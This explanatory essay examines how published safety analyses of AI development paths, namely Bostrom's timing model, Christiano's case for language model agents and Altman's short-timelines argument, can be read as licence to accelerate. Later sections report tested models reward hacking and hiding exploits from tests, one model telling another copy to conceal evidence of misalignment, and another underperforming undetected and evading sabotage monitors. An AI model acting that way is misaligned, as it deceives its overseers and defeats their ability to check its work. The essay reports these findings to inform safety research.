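# How safety analyses of AI development paths can be misused or do harm

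## What is a safety analysis of an AI development path, and how can it do harm?

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare the routes by which engineers might build much more capable systems. They ask whether one kind of system would be easier to control than another, or whether the world would be safer if the most powerful systems arrived later. Philosophers and think tanks publish these comparisons, and their readers can include people who decide what to build or fund. The researchers usually hope to reduce the danger, but critics worry that publishing a finding about risk can also increase the danger, because a reader may take the finding as permission to go ahead or as a reason to hurry.

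A development path is a technical route to more capable AI, defined by what engineers build (the design) and when and how fast they build it (the timing). One design is an agent that repeatedly calls a language model to carry out a long task. Another is whole brain emulation, which runs a detailed copy of a particular human brain on a computer. A safety analysis is a published assessment of how dangerous a path is, alone or compared with others. Many such analyses concern superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

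### Comparing designs and comparing timings

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether promoting brain emulation would make the world safer. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of that part of the book, he concluded that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, to emulated minds. A second transition, to fully artificial intelligence, would still follow, and it is unclear whether the two together are safer than one. Bostrom therefore did not claim that emulation is safer overall, though a reader could come away with that impression. Emulation looks better to someone who doubts that humans will solve the problem of controlling a superintelligence and who expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time anyway. Someone who worries about neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying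 any particular brain, would see emulation less favorably.

For a comparison of timings, take Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. His simplest model supposes that people alive today have on average 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it, because medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Let *x* be the probability that launching it now kills everyone. Launching then lengthens the average remaining life whenever

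(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. Nearly all the force comes from the 1,400. If superintelligence stretched remaining life only to 60 years, the same inequality would put the ceiling at a third.

Bostrom then adds the option of delaying the launch. A delay gives safety researchers time to lower *x*, but people keep dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. In most of the settings he tried, the best delay was a few years or less. Long delays were best only when the risk started very high and safety work moved at a moderate pace, fast enough to make waiting worthwhile but too slow to finish early.

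The model counts only the interests of people who already exist, a stance philosophers call person-affecting. This choice matters a great deal. Bostrom notes in a footnote that his 2003 paper, which also counted future generations, found that even very long delays could in theory be best if they lowered the risk of extinction. He also writes that the 2026 analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He immediately follows this with a slogan for anyone who wants a practical upshot anyway, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should develop the capability quickly and then perhaps pause before deploying it fully.

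Timing analyses can also recommend slower AI development. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence to 2040.

### Why anyone wants a ranking

Much of the demand for such comparisons comes from the idea of differential technological development, which Bostrom named in *Existential Risks* (2002). It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the hazards of other technologies. Bostrom argued that bans are weak because many states act independently and nobody can watch all of them, so somebody will probably develop any technology with large commercial potential. If the technology is a weapon that copies itself, a single breach could be fatal. But people can still influence how fast each technology arrives and in what order. With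 nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had offensive capabilities.

Bostrom's 2014 book defended the idea against a stronger fatalism by arguing that funding can change when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context. He argued that these circumstances matter even if continued research will eventually give people every important capability that any possible technology could provide. *Differential technological development*, a forum summary, quotes the passage.

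Anyone who accepts this needs to rank technologies. A funder who wants to speed up the protective technology must first judge which one is protective, and for AI that judgement is a safety analysis. There is already demand for such analyses. IFP's *Preparing for Launch* applies the idea to public investment and looks for the right sequence of technologies, while *Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, aims to explore when and how anyone could put it into practice.

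The first attempt at a ranking is a reason for caution. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence itself among the technologies especially worth promoting, and called getting it early "desirable". He argued that the world would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that an early superintelligence could advise on policy and help build defences against nanotechnology sooner. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) objected that if superintelligence helps attackers more than defenders, it makes things worse. He suspected that few people would still count work on it as protective, and wondered whether the old list reflected what people feared at the time, which around 2002 was nanotechnology. But he was coming to find it at least plausible that protective work will need superintelligence.

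Nielsen gave other examples where the label depends on who applies it. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that no longer fears retaliation may be more willing to strike first. He added, without naming a case, that funding decisions increasingly rest on the idea, so a wrong label could do harm at some scale.

### Four effects

A safety analysis can do damage in at least four ways, and one publication can have several of these effects at once.

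- A reader takes the analysis for an endorsement. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, counts Bostrom's 2026 paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, the view that development should go faster, despite its disclaimer about policy.
- Somebody turns the danger into a reason for speed. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that those who have superintelligence will completely dominate those who do not, and on that premise a rival's progress becomes a reason to get there first.
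- Funders move money to the path that came out better. A foundation that reads only that brain emulation probably lowers the first risk might start paying for brain scanning, whatever the summary adds about the second.
- People repeat the finding and drop its conditions. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, headed his account of Bostrom's timing paper "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

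In the last example, Clark, who works at Anthropic, an AI developer, wrote a fairly full summary. He reported that the answer depends on the initial risk and on the pace of safety research, and he compared a well-timed pause to catching a falling knife. But he left out the two limits that most restrict the result: the model excludes future generations, and Bostrom said that it does not on its own support any policy. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) relayed the paper's abstract, so its readers learned about the person-affecting stance but would have missed the policy disclaimer, which Bostrom put in the body and the conclusion but not in the abstract.

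Readers had already argued about this risk. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one critic expected people to quote it loosely, keeping only Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition and a vague sense that acceleration is good. Another objected that the choice of ethical framework settles the answer before any modelling starts and should therefore be stated up front. Bostrom asked whether it could be more up front than in the title, which includes the subtitle "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". The second critic answered, rightly it seems, that existing people also care about what happens after them, so a reader could see the subtitle and not realize that the model leaves out concern for later generations.

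Bostrom's defence of publishing was better than his defence of the title. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but that if ethics is complicated, it helps to work out the implications of one part at a time. His earlier papers had done the same for the opposite stance. Philosophers ordinarily work this way, and a rule against it would also have blocked the 2003 result, which supported long delays.

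### Distortion, bad luck and error

The word "misuse" covers three different situations in which a bad outcome follows a safety analysis, and they need different remedies.

A person deliberately distorts an analysis when they know its conditions and hide them. Proving this requires evidence of what the person knew, and a missing caveat is weak evidence because people often leave things out when they summarise. Nothing in Clark's newsletter suggests intent. Haggstrom makes a related charge against Bostrom himself. He calls the passage on the person-affecting stance "a kind of deniability clause", which would let Bostrom argue for speed and disown the recommendation when challenged. Bostrom does distinguish between the model and his own view in his LessWrong replies, but this is as consistent with sincerity as with Haggstrom's suspicion.

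A true finding can also do harm when it is used honestly. Suppose emulation makes the first transition safer, and a government promotes it for that reason. If the second transition then goes worse than a single direct transition to AI would have, the government has raised the total danger.

The analysis may also be wrong. The standard example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Many of its physicists joined because they feared Hitler might get the bomb first, although they were acting on that fear rather than on a published study. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, judges that the fear was reasonable given the evidence they had but turned out to be unfounded.

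An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. This definition excludes false information, so a mistaken safety analysis can do harm without being an information hazard.

The concept helps most with the case of honest use, and one variety, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard, closely fits comparisons of designs. Pointing to an especially potent idea can increase risk even when the idea is already public, because it saves others the search. An author who warns about the design that would become powerful soonest also tells an ambitious developer where to look. Bostrom granted that thinking about a field of risk might do more harm than good, but said that one likes to believe it usually does more good. He also noted that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, since secrecy suggests that the idea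 is valuable.

### Cause or pretext

A bad outcome can follow the publication of a safety analysis without being caused by it. To check whether it was, one can trace who read the analysis, what they decided and what resulted, and ask at each step what would have happened without the analysis.

Suppose a company speeds up a project in March and cites a paper from February. If its records show that managers had set the faster schedule the previous autumn, the paper was a pretext. If the records show a slower plan, then a meeting about the paper, then a faster plan, that is evidence that the paper caused the change. In that case, the next step is to find out whether the faster plan changed anything outside the company.

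There is a general reason to suspect pretext. *Differential technological development* reproduces a footnote in which Bostrom observes that scientists often call it futile to cut a field's funding because others will do the work anyway, but almost nobody uses the same argument against increasing the funding. He suspects a self-serving bias that makes researchers welcome nearly any argument for more money. He also sees a less flattering logic, that if the harm will come regardless, a country may as well benefit from being the inventor. People in that position will find a paper to cite, and if it were unavailable they would probably cite another.

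Bostrom's own timing paper is a good case for the test. Its main consideration is that people alive now are at risk of dying within the century and advanced technology may save them, so the person-affecting view favours speed. This was not new at publication, since *Superintelligence 27* already lists it from the 2014 book. The 2026 paper added models, numbers and a memorable slogan, which could attract attention even if the idea was old. At the next link, there are documented readings, including Clark's and Haggstrom's, but neither of them identifies a decision that the paper changed.

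Haggstrom worries that Bostrom's paper will "further fuel" the state of mind of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. But he also describes Amodei as intelligent enough to see through the paper's weaknesses and already highly motivated to press ahead, more by glory and ambition than by commercial incentives. If he is right, Amodei would press ahead without the paper. The paper might make him more comfortable doing so, which would be a real effect, but small and very hard to observe.

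The role of fear of a German bomb changed over the course of the Manhattan Project. It led physicists to join, but it explains much less about why they stayed. Bostrom recounts that the physicist Richard Feynman thought his original decision was justified, but that he had failed morally by not reconsidering it once it was clear that Germany had no bomb and could be beaten without one. President Truman, rather than any physicist, then decided to use the weapon, possibly for several reasons. Someone who blames the initial fear for the final outcome has to show that it still mattered at each of these points.

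An analysis can affect what happens even when a company cites it only as a pretext for a decision it has already made. A respectable citation may persuade a board member or regulator to let the project continue when they would otherwise have stopped it. Evidence of this would be an objection that someone dropped after hearing the citation.

The same test applies to claims of benefit. Suppose a developer slows down and cites the AI Futures Project's proposal for 2040. The proposal made a difference only to the extent that the developer would otherwise have kept going, and the slowdown made the world safer only if no competitor took the developer's place. Delay also carries risks, such as the overhang that builds up when chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause.

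## If one design is judged safer, should it be built faster?

Language model agents, which work by calling a language model repeatedly, are a good example for this question. In July 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called them "an unusually safe way to build powerful AI systems". He made the claim in an essay arguing that a team he had helped set up should publish more findings from its tests of what agents could do. One objection was that publishing would help people build better agents, and he replied in part that better agents might not be a bad thing. When a reader remarked that the case for publishing could stand without this point, Christiano agreed that the rest of the essay was probably more important.

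### Why agents looked safer in 2023

Christiano thought the danger of an AI takeover came mainly from scaling up black-box optimisation, in which engineers train an ever larger network on results and cannot see how it produces them. The agents he had in mind spread the work over many small calls to a language model. AutoGPT, a popular program that spring, took a goal in plain English, prompted a language model for the next step, carried it out and repeated the process. A person could understand each step, and the parts of the system passed results to one another in words.

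The model in such an agent proposes steps by predicting what a person would consider sensible. Nobody has to turn the goal into a number for training to maximise. Christiano thought this would protect against reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the intended task. He thought agents could reach human-level usefulness before serious reward hacking appeared.

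A good agent program also gets more out of the same model, so agents could reach any given level of ability with weaker models inside them. Christiano expected this to reduce the risk of deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. He thought that risk depended on the complexity of what engineers train end to end, meaning as one piece and on its final results. Overseers would also have more places to look and intervene. In the longer run he hoped to use agents to build systems that are smarter than people and still trustworthy, an approach he had favoured for about seven years.

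He concluded that, for "a fixed level of capability," everyone is safer the more developers rely on agents rather than larger models.

He was ambivalent about the net effect of improving agents. Success would attract more investment to machine learning generally and leave less time to prepare. He guessed that the effect was still positive, partly because of the overhang argument that early progress on agents slows later progress. But he was hesitant about deliberately accelerating agents for safety's sake, and wrote that he "would strongly discourage anyone from pursuing it", mostly because companies were already looking for these improvements and a safety researcher who joined in would add very little. That reason applies less well to a government or a large investor, who might add a lot.

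### From "safer" to "faster"

In August 2023 the AI governance researcher Zach Stein-Perlman asked which kinds of AI system are relatively safe and "should be boosted". He left the question open, but anyone who believes in differential technological development needs an answer to it. As an example he quoted Christiano's guess that a small move towards better agents and smaller models would make the world safer "if you hold capability fixed". Christiano was comparing two worlds with equally capable AI, so boosting agents would lead to the safer one only if something else kept capability at the same level.

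To get from "safer at equal capability" to "speed it up", one needs at least these premises:

1. At equal capability, agents are less dangerous than the alternative.
2. The agents that people would build faster are the kind that earned this judgement.
3. The extra effort achieves something that companies were not about to do anyway.
4. Better agents take the place of larger models instead of adding to them.
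5. The safety gained outweighs the preparation time lost when powerful systems arrive sooner.

Christiano argued that agents are safer than larger models at equal capability, and he doubted that extra effort would achieve much. To conclude that agents should be built faster, one must also assume that better agents would take the place of larger models. A reader who forgets the words "hold capability fixed" assumes this without noticing.

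To illustrate the gap with a toy calculation, suppose that a system's capability is *M* + *S*, where *M* comes from the model and *S* from the agent program around it. Suppose also that its danger is *aM* + *bS*, with *b* smaller than *a* because people can oversee the agent program more easily. Christiano's comparison swaps one unit of *M* for one unit of *S*, which leaves capability unchanged and lowers the danger by *a* − *b*.

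Now somebody boosts *S* by one unit, and developers respond by using *k* units less of *M*. The danger changes by

*b* − *ka*,

so it falls only if *k* is greater than *b*/*a*. If capability from the agent program is a third as dangerous as capability from the model, each unit of it has to displace more than a third of a unit from the model. If it displaces nothing, the danger rises by *b*, however well agents compare with their rival. Real risks surely do not add up this neatly, and the sum ignores timing altogether. Still, a safety analysis that compares designs at equal capability can at best estimate *b*/*a*, and the decision also depends on *k*. Christiano's own expectation that better agents would attract money to machine learning as a whole suggests that *k* is small in the short run, or even negative.

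One commenter on Christiano's essay argued that if agents are clearly the easiest route to powerful AI, developers will take it anyway, so there is less reason to help them. Speeding up agents makes more sense when a more dangerous route looks about as easy, because it might then change which route developers choose. The commenter knew of no such route, and thought the one some alignment researchers had suggested, older-style agents that learn by reinforcement, was substantially harder. The commenter also pointed out that relying on agents could be good even if the next improvement to an agent program is not safer than the next improvement to a model.

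The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a more ambitious case in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*. They describe agents that keep their goals, beliefs and plans as written sentences. An ordinary learning system rewarded for opening chests may come to value keys for their own sake and keep collecting them when it already has too many. With a language agent, someone can just tell it that the keys are for opening the chests. Overseers can also read the agent's plans and switch it off if they find a dangerous one.

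Their starting point was an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who put the chance of a catastrophe from loss of control, given that someone builds human-level general AI, at about 10%:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.1.

The factors include whether AI systems seek power and whether people fail to stop them. In their cautious version, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini halved the first and third factors and cut the second by a quarter, which gave 1.9%. In a bolder version, they divided the first and third by ten and halved the second, which gave about 0.05%. They chose these reductions to illustrate what words like "very substantially" might mean, and did not base them on measurements. The calculation also assumes that someone has built such an AI, so it leaves out how soon that happens, which is one of the main things a push would change.

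Early in their paper, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) ask people to give "priority" to research into the capabilities of language agents. Near the end, they write that their "recommendation is not to improve agential capabilities" and that their claim is conditional: if people are investing in agents, language agents are the safest kind to invest in. They grant that it may be safer not to build agents at all. The conditional version is much easier to defend because it takes the investment as given and is only about where the money should go. In a summary on the paper's journal page, the emphasis is on "the importance of investing in language agent research", and the "if" is missing. The opening of the paper supports that summary, so it is not really a distortion.

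"Safer" may also refer to only one kind of danger. A critic, Yum, objected that a system that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a malicious user, so aligning AI could make the world less safe overall. Kirk-Giannini replied that he and Goldstein had claimed only a lower probability of catastrophe from loss of control. That is a fair reading of their paper, but a funder who wants to reduce the total danger would also have to count the risk of misuse.

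### How the premises fared

In 2023 people already disagreed about whether developers would build the kind of agent Christiano had in mind. One commenter thought his description fitted few real systems, because AutoGPT did not really work and handing parts of a task to separate processes hardly ever beat a good prompt. Another reader offered a counterexample in Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft decently. Its creators' experiments had shown that the parts of the program around the model mattered.

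The first commenter expected developers to turn to training agents in complicated game-like environments with end-to-end reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The resulting agents would be hard to audit. The commenter ranked this path "among the worst ways AI could develop" in terms of ease of alignment.

Christiano offered to bet on his guess that end-to-end optimisation would make at most a marginal difference to performance, and that models trained this way would still reason in steps that at least look human. He also revised the essay to stress that he meant better programs around the model, not better ways of training agents end to end.

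The commenter was right about training methods. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* dates the change to 2024, when developers began to scale up reinforcement learning to train models to generate chains of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. In *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a forum post from the same period, the writer said they had hoped companies would stick to "pure language modeling". The writer admitted to having few credible reports on how companies trained their latest models, but OpenAI had said that it used reinforcement learning to train its reasoning model o1.

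Christiano did favour a form of reinforcement learning in which an overseer scores a proposed action on its merits and the action's actual consequences do not affect the reward. He was also right that written reasoning would become more important. But reward now shaped that reasoning, so a readable chain of thought was weaker evidence that the system worked the way a person would.

The evidence on reward hacking fits the 2023 forecast less well. The team for which Christiano wrote his essay later became METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. In June METR (2026) published a test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, run inside a simple agent program. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had evaluated in that program. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case the model hid exploits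 in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR found so much cheating that it did not consider any of its estimates of the model's abilities robust.

METR added that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

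Another commenter had described in 2023 how such behaviour could arise even in an agent with an overseer. If one model scores the actions that another proposes, and engineers tune the proposing model to get more of its actions accepted, it may learn to exploit weaknesses in the scoring model. Overseeing each step therefore does not rule out reward hacking if the agent is trained to win the overseer's approval.

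Christiano did not define "human-level usefulness" or "serious", and whether METR's finding refutes him depends on what he meant by them. If usefulness means doing a researcher's whole job, reward hacking came first, because METR believed that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. If it means something looser, useful agents arguably came first. Either way, people who deploy agents can no longer assume that reward hacking is a distant problem.

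The finding counts against the agents that companies built. It is much weaker evidence about agents assembled from weak models and readable steps, because nobody seems to have compared such an agent with an equally capable system trained end to end. Christiano's original claim could still be true. The premise that failed was that faster progress on "agents" would mean progress on his kind of agent.

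Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also assumed that the model inside an agent would not know that its outputs were driving the agent's actions, and that it could not store a secret plan because people could read the agent's memory. But METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation, including by reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI also reported incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. A readable memory still helps, but one can no longer assume the model is unaware that people can read it.

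Readable reasoning did bring a benefit. METR, which had access to the model's raw chain of thought, was reassured that people had caught the misbehaviour, since worse tendencies would probably have shown up too. It partly credited OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought, because such training would have pushed the model to hide its intentions. This supports Christiano's view that legible steps make oversight easier. METR warned that it might become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

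OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor but also harder to monitor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, it has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

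This is close to the combination of less visible misbehaviour and less revealing reasoning that METR described in June. It does not show that Astra is hiding anything. The findings on evasion come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade, and the company found no sign of secret messages inside innocent-looking text. But the drop in flags would be more reassuring if the reasoning had stayed as readable as before.

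OpenAI researchers had anticipated the problem. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, several of them, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that described the chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" means of monitoring.

The design itself may also be changing. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers the use of looped transformers, networks that run their internal calculations through the same layers several times. Such a network can do more of its thinking before it writes anything down. The safety experts quoted in the article feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs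 the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. A company could adopt looped transformers and still call its product a language model agent, so an investor who backed agents in 2023 for their readability might now be funding a quite different design.

Finally, there is little sign that agents kept the models inside them small. OpenAI calls Astra the most capable model it has broadly deployed, and tested it on agent tasks. Companies have improved models and agent programs together. Models might have grown even faster without agents, but in terms of the toy calculation, it is hard to point to any displacement.

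### Pairing a push with a limit

*International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, by the research organisation Forethought, contains probably the best current case for favouring safer capabilities, and it addresses the missing premise directly. Forethought sorts AI by what it can do instead of by how engineers build it. It wants to limit capabilities that pose major risks, permit generally useful ones, such as cancer screening, and encourage those that help people cope with the other risks, such as forecasting.

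Forethought worries most about AI that can do AI research. Once AI can fully automate that research, progress could become extremely fast, leaving people little time to respond. Forethought therefore suggests that an international project should have a monopoly on training runs that exceed a threshold of computing power and aim either to automate machine learning research or chip design, or to produce potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still do other advanced work. One version would require permission for every run above the threshold, and a looser version would ban only the dangerous ones.

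Governments would meanwhile pay for the helpful kind, for example through grants, prizes or advance promises to buy access to systems that reach a given standard. Forethought's examples include forecasting tools and AI that analyses policy, helps people think through ethical problems or finds agreements that would benefit both sides. It argues that some of these tools are worth sharing with a rival country, since both gain if each can find good treaties. Countries outside the project would also have less reason to race, because they would already get many of the benefits.

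The proposal is stronger than a plain call to boost a safer design because it includes a cap. The 2023 thought experiment assumed "holding capability fixed", whereas this proposal would partly enforce it with a rule. It therefore wouldn't rely on helpful systems crowding out dangerous ones.

But the rule has to be workable, and one reader replied that it would be hard to define clearly which AI can meaningfully do AI research. Forethought's partial answer is that laws against financial fraud function without a precise list of what counts as fraud. Only a handful of companies could afford such large training runs, so inspectors could watch them closely. The comparison with fraud is not entirely convincing, though. Courts can judge fraud case by case after the damage is done, but a single undetected breach of the rule on AI research could cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

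Forethought acknowledges that outsiders might train a permitted model further until it has a prohibited capability, and that such problems may prove too difficult. It still thinks it could be worth accepting a little more risk from dangerous capabilities in return for more benefit from helpful ones. That judgement depends on the sizes of the risk and the benefit, and Forethought gives no numbers for either. It also labels the note as closer to work in progress than its usual publications, and the note's author does not plan to take the research further.

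Forethought's *AI tools for existential security* observes that people can often accelerate beneficial applications on their own, while delaying dangerous capabilities may require consensus. This is a good practical reason to start with acceleration, but someone who acts alone does so without the limits on dangerous capabilities that the proposal also calls for. The risk is probably small if the work is building an interface or persuading officials to adopt a tool, because that adds little to AI's general capabilities. It grows if the application needs a stronger general-purpose model.

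Language model agents are hard to place in this scheme. An agent that can write software, run it and fix the errors can do much of the work of AI research, which is the capability Forethought most wants to limit. Christiano's comparison favours the design, while Forethought would restrict one of its most valuable uses. These positions are compatible, because Christiano asked how to build a system of a given ability and Forethought asks which abilities people should build at all. But a funder who read only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

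### Did anyone act on the 2023 argument?

There is no known record of a developer or investor speeding up work on agents because of what Christiano, or Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, wrote in 2023. That is only weak evidence that nobody did, because companies seldom publish the reasoning behind their research budgets. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini predicted that the safety benefits of language agents would attract investment. But they also expected these agents to be more capable and easier to use than their rivals, and those advantages would have been enough to attract most investors.

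People were also interested in agents before the argument was made. Christiano noted that AutoGPT and LangChain, a toolkit for building such programs, had caught on before they really worked, and that people had independently developed similar tools several times. A company that took his reasons seriously would have relied on weaker models and avoided training agents on their results. The industry instead moved towards reinforcement learning and stronger models, so the argument does not fit well with what companies did, even as a pretext.

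The essay's one traceable effect was on a reader, who commented that it had helped them decide which technical information is fine to share. They considered it acceptable to share methods for getting more out of a model, including prompting, agent programs and further training, provided that these did not increase hidden reasoning. In 2023 that condition was fairly easy to apply to further training, but such training has since come to include the large-scale reinforcement learning that Christiano's critic had warned about.

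## Can building AI sooner be the safer choice?

Bostrom's timing model favours speed mainly because people die of ordinary causes while they wait for AI. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had made a less intuitive claim in the company's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, that getting powerful AI sooner could make its arrival less dangerous. Altman defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.

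Altman sorted possible futures into four groups, by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, is slow or fast. According to *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a forum copy of the post with readers' comments, many people at OpenAI thought the "safest quadrant" was a short wait followed by a slow takeoff. They expected a short wait to make coordination between developers easier. They also thought it would make a slow takeoff more likely by reducing the "compute overhang", unused processing power that could produce a sudden jump once somebody exploits it. A slow takeoff would leave more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and for society to adapt.

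### How going faster could slow things down later

A reader replying to *Against "argument from overhang risk"* imagined every lab stopping the training of larger models for three years while chipmakers released three new generations of graphics card, each four times as good as the last. When the pause ended, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute (4 × 4 × 4). Labs with that much extra compute could skip several intermediate generations of AI, and nobody would have had time to study them. The 64 is only an illustration, because the reader took the factor of four from a single past generation of consumer cards.

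Now suppose that labs use each new chip as it arrives. No stock of unused chips builds up, so progress can go only about as fast as factories deliver chips. An AGI built early, when chips are scarce, would have little spare computing power to expand into.

A pause does not always lead to a jump in progress when it ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for rapid progress after a policy that limits training compute: somebody suddenly lifts or evades the limit, and progress can largely catch up to where it would have been. If labs catch up completely, the pause has only squeezed the same progress into less time. If they resume at the old rate, a one-year pause delays everything by a year and the overhang argument fails. *Cruxes for overhang* places the truth somewhere between these two models but leaves open exactly where.

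There is a little historical evidence that a technology can catch up after a period of restraint, an effect called overhang, but this is far from automatic. In a discussion titled *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, one participant looked at the total tonnage of many countries' navies from 1865 to 2011, a period that includes the years between the world wars when treaties limited warship building. The American navy seemed to show an overhang and the Italian navy perhaps did, but the other great powers' navies did not.

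*Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that slowing down directly gives people more time, while catching up afterwards takes some of it back. The second effect can be larger than the first, but the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that it is in a particular case.

Readers of Altman's post also understood the word "overhang" in different ways. One pointed out that in 2023 developers could still spend much more on compute, so an AGI built very soon would seem to arrive with a large overhang. Another thought Altman meant that after ten more years of better chips, a small cluster or even a laptop might run an AGI. In that sense, an early AGI does face a smaller overhang. Both readings are reasonable, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether building AGI sooner reduces the overhang.

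### The case in its strongest form

Altman had given his reasons in a single sentence. He had also called short timelines safer in an interview, but a reader of *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* could only guess why he said "safer" and not just "better". Later in 2023, Hadshar and Lintz tried to write out the whole argument in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*.

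They had no contact with OpenAI's leadership and filled many gaps themselves, hoping that Altman would recognise the result as his own reasoning. Neither fully accepted the case, and they withheld an overall verdict, but they found it stronger than they had expected. They also thought that if the case was wrong, convincing people at OpenAI might be very important, and that doing so would require understanding the company's view.

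Hadshar and Lintz started from the premise that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast one with sudden jumps. Governments have time to respond, and researchers can use each generation of models to help make the next one safe, which works better when the two generations are close in ability. The drawback is that powerful models spread to more companies and countries than if one lab leapt ahead. Hadshar and Lintz thought that building powerful AI soon would partly offset this, because the leaders would still be a few Western companies. One reader objected that even a slow takeoff would be very fast for society, and that people might be unable to adapt to sufficiently capable AI at any speed.

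The case for hurrying depends most on the next premise, that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon. Hadshar and Lintz conceded that a long wait followed by an equally slow takeoff would be better still. But they argued that coordination was unusually easy in 2023, because there were only a handful of leading labs, all Western and most openly worried about AI risk, and because training took so much compute that everyone could see who was doing it. Later there might be more labs, including Chinese ones, and a surplus of chips. They admitted in footnotes that future labs might be more cautious if awareness of the risk spread, and that a more intense race could undo the advantage of a low overhang.

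A reader replied that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology, but that a company can choose to accelerate. The reader imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, takeoff is fast and safety is hard, and acceleration lowers the chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In the other, overhangs matter a lot and safety is merely tricky, and acceleration raises the chance from 5% to 50%. The average chance of survival is 25% with acceleration and 3% without, so the reader preferred to accelerate.

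Accelerating is much safer in this example because survival in the harder world is almost hopeless whatever anyone does. If slower work could raise the chance of survival in that world to 60%, the average chance without acceleration would be 32.5%, and not accelerating would be safer.

Even if building AI sooner makes takeoff slower, it leaves less time before takeoff. Hadshar and Lintz therefore needed a further premise, that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. During takeoff, safety researchers could experiment on very powerful systems, and regulators tend to act only once they can see what they are regulating.

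In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander doubted that building AI sooner would be safer. The safety researchers he had spoken to already had plenty of work to do on existing models. They could probably do better work with more advanced ones, but this advantage was not overwhelming, and they would have most liked to understand the current generation before the next came out. One of them said that the arguments for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

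Alexander also pointed out that wanting a gradual transition doesn't justify going at full speed. A developer who wanted society to adapt step by step would release a model, then wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing another. OpenAI, by contrast, had released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within a few months.

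The last premise is that people can survive even the safest path. Hadshar and Lintz said they understood this part least, because neither had technical expertise. They supposed that leading developers would slow down together once a test revealed dangerous capabilities, and that AI assistants would help with the safety research. A reader doubted that anybody could measure the true abilities of an AI smarter than its testers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), has since described a version of this problem in *An Alien Mind*, writing that as AI overtakes humans in more respects, it becomes harder to understand exactly how capable it is.

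### One day now against half a day later

Christiano, who reviewed a draft of Altman's post, quantified the tradeoff in his July 2023 essay. He thought language model agents were a safer design, and he worried that if hardly anyone worked on them, easy improvements would accumulate until a rush of investment produced them all at once.

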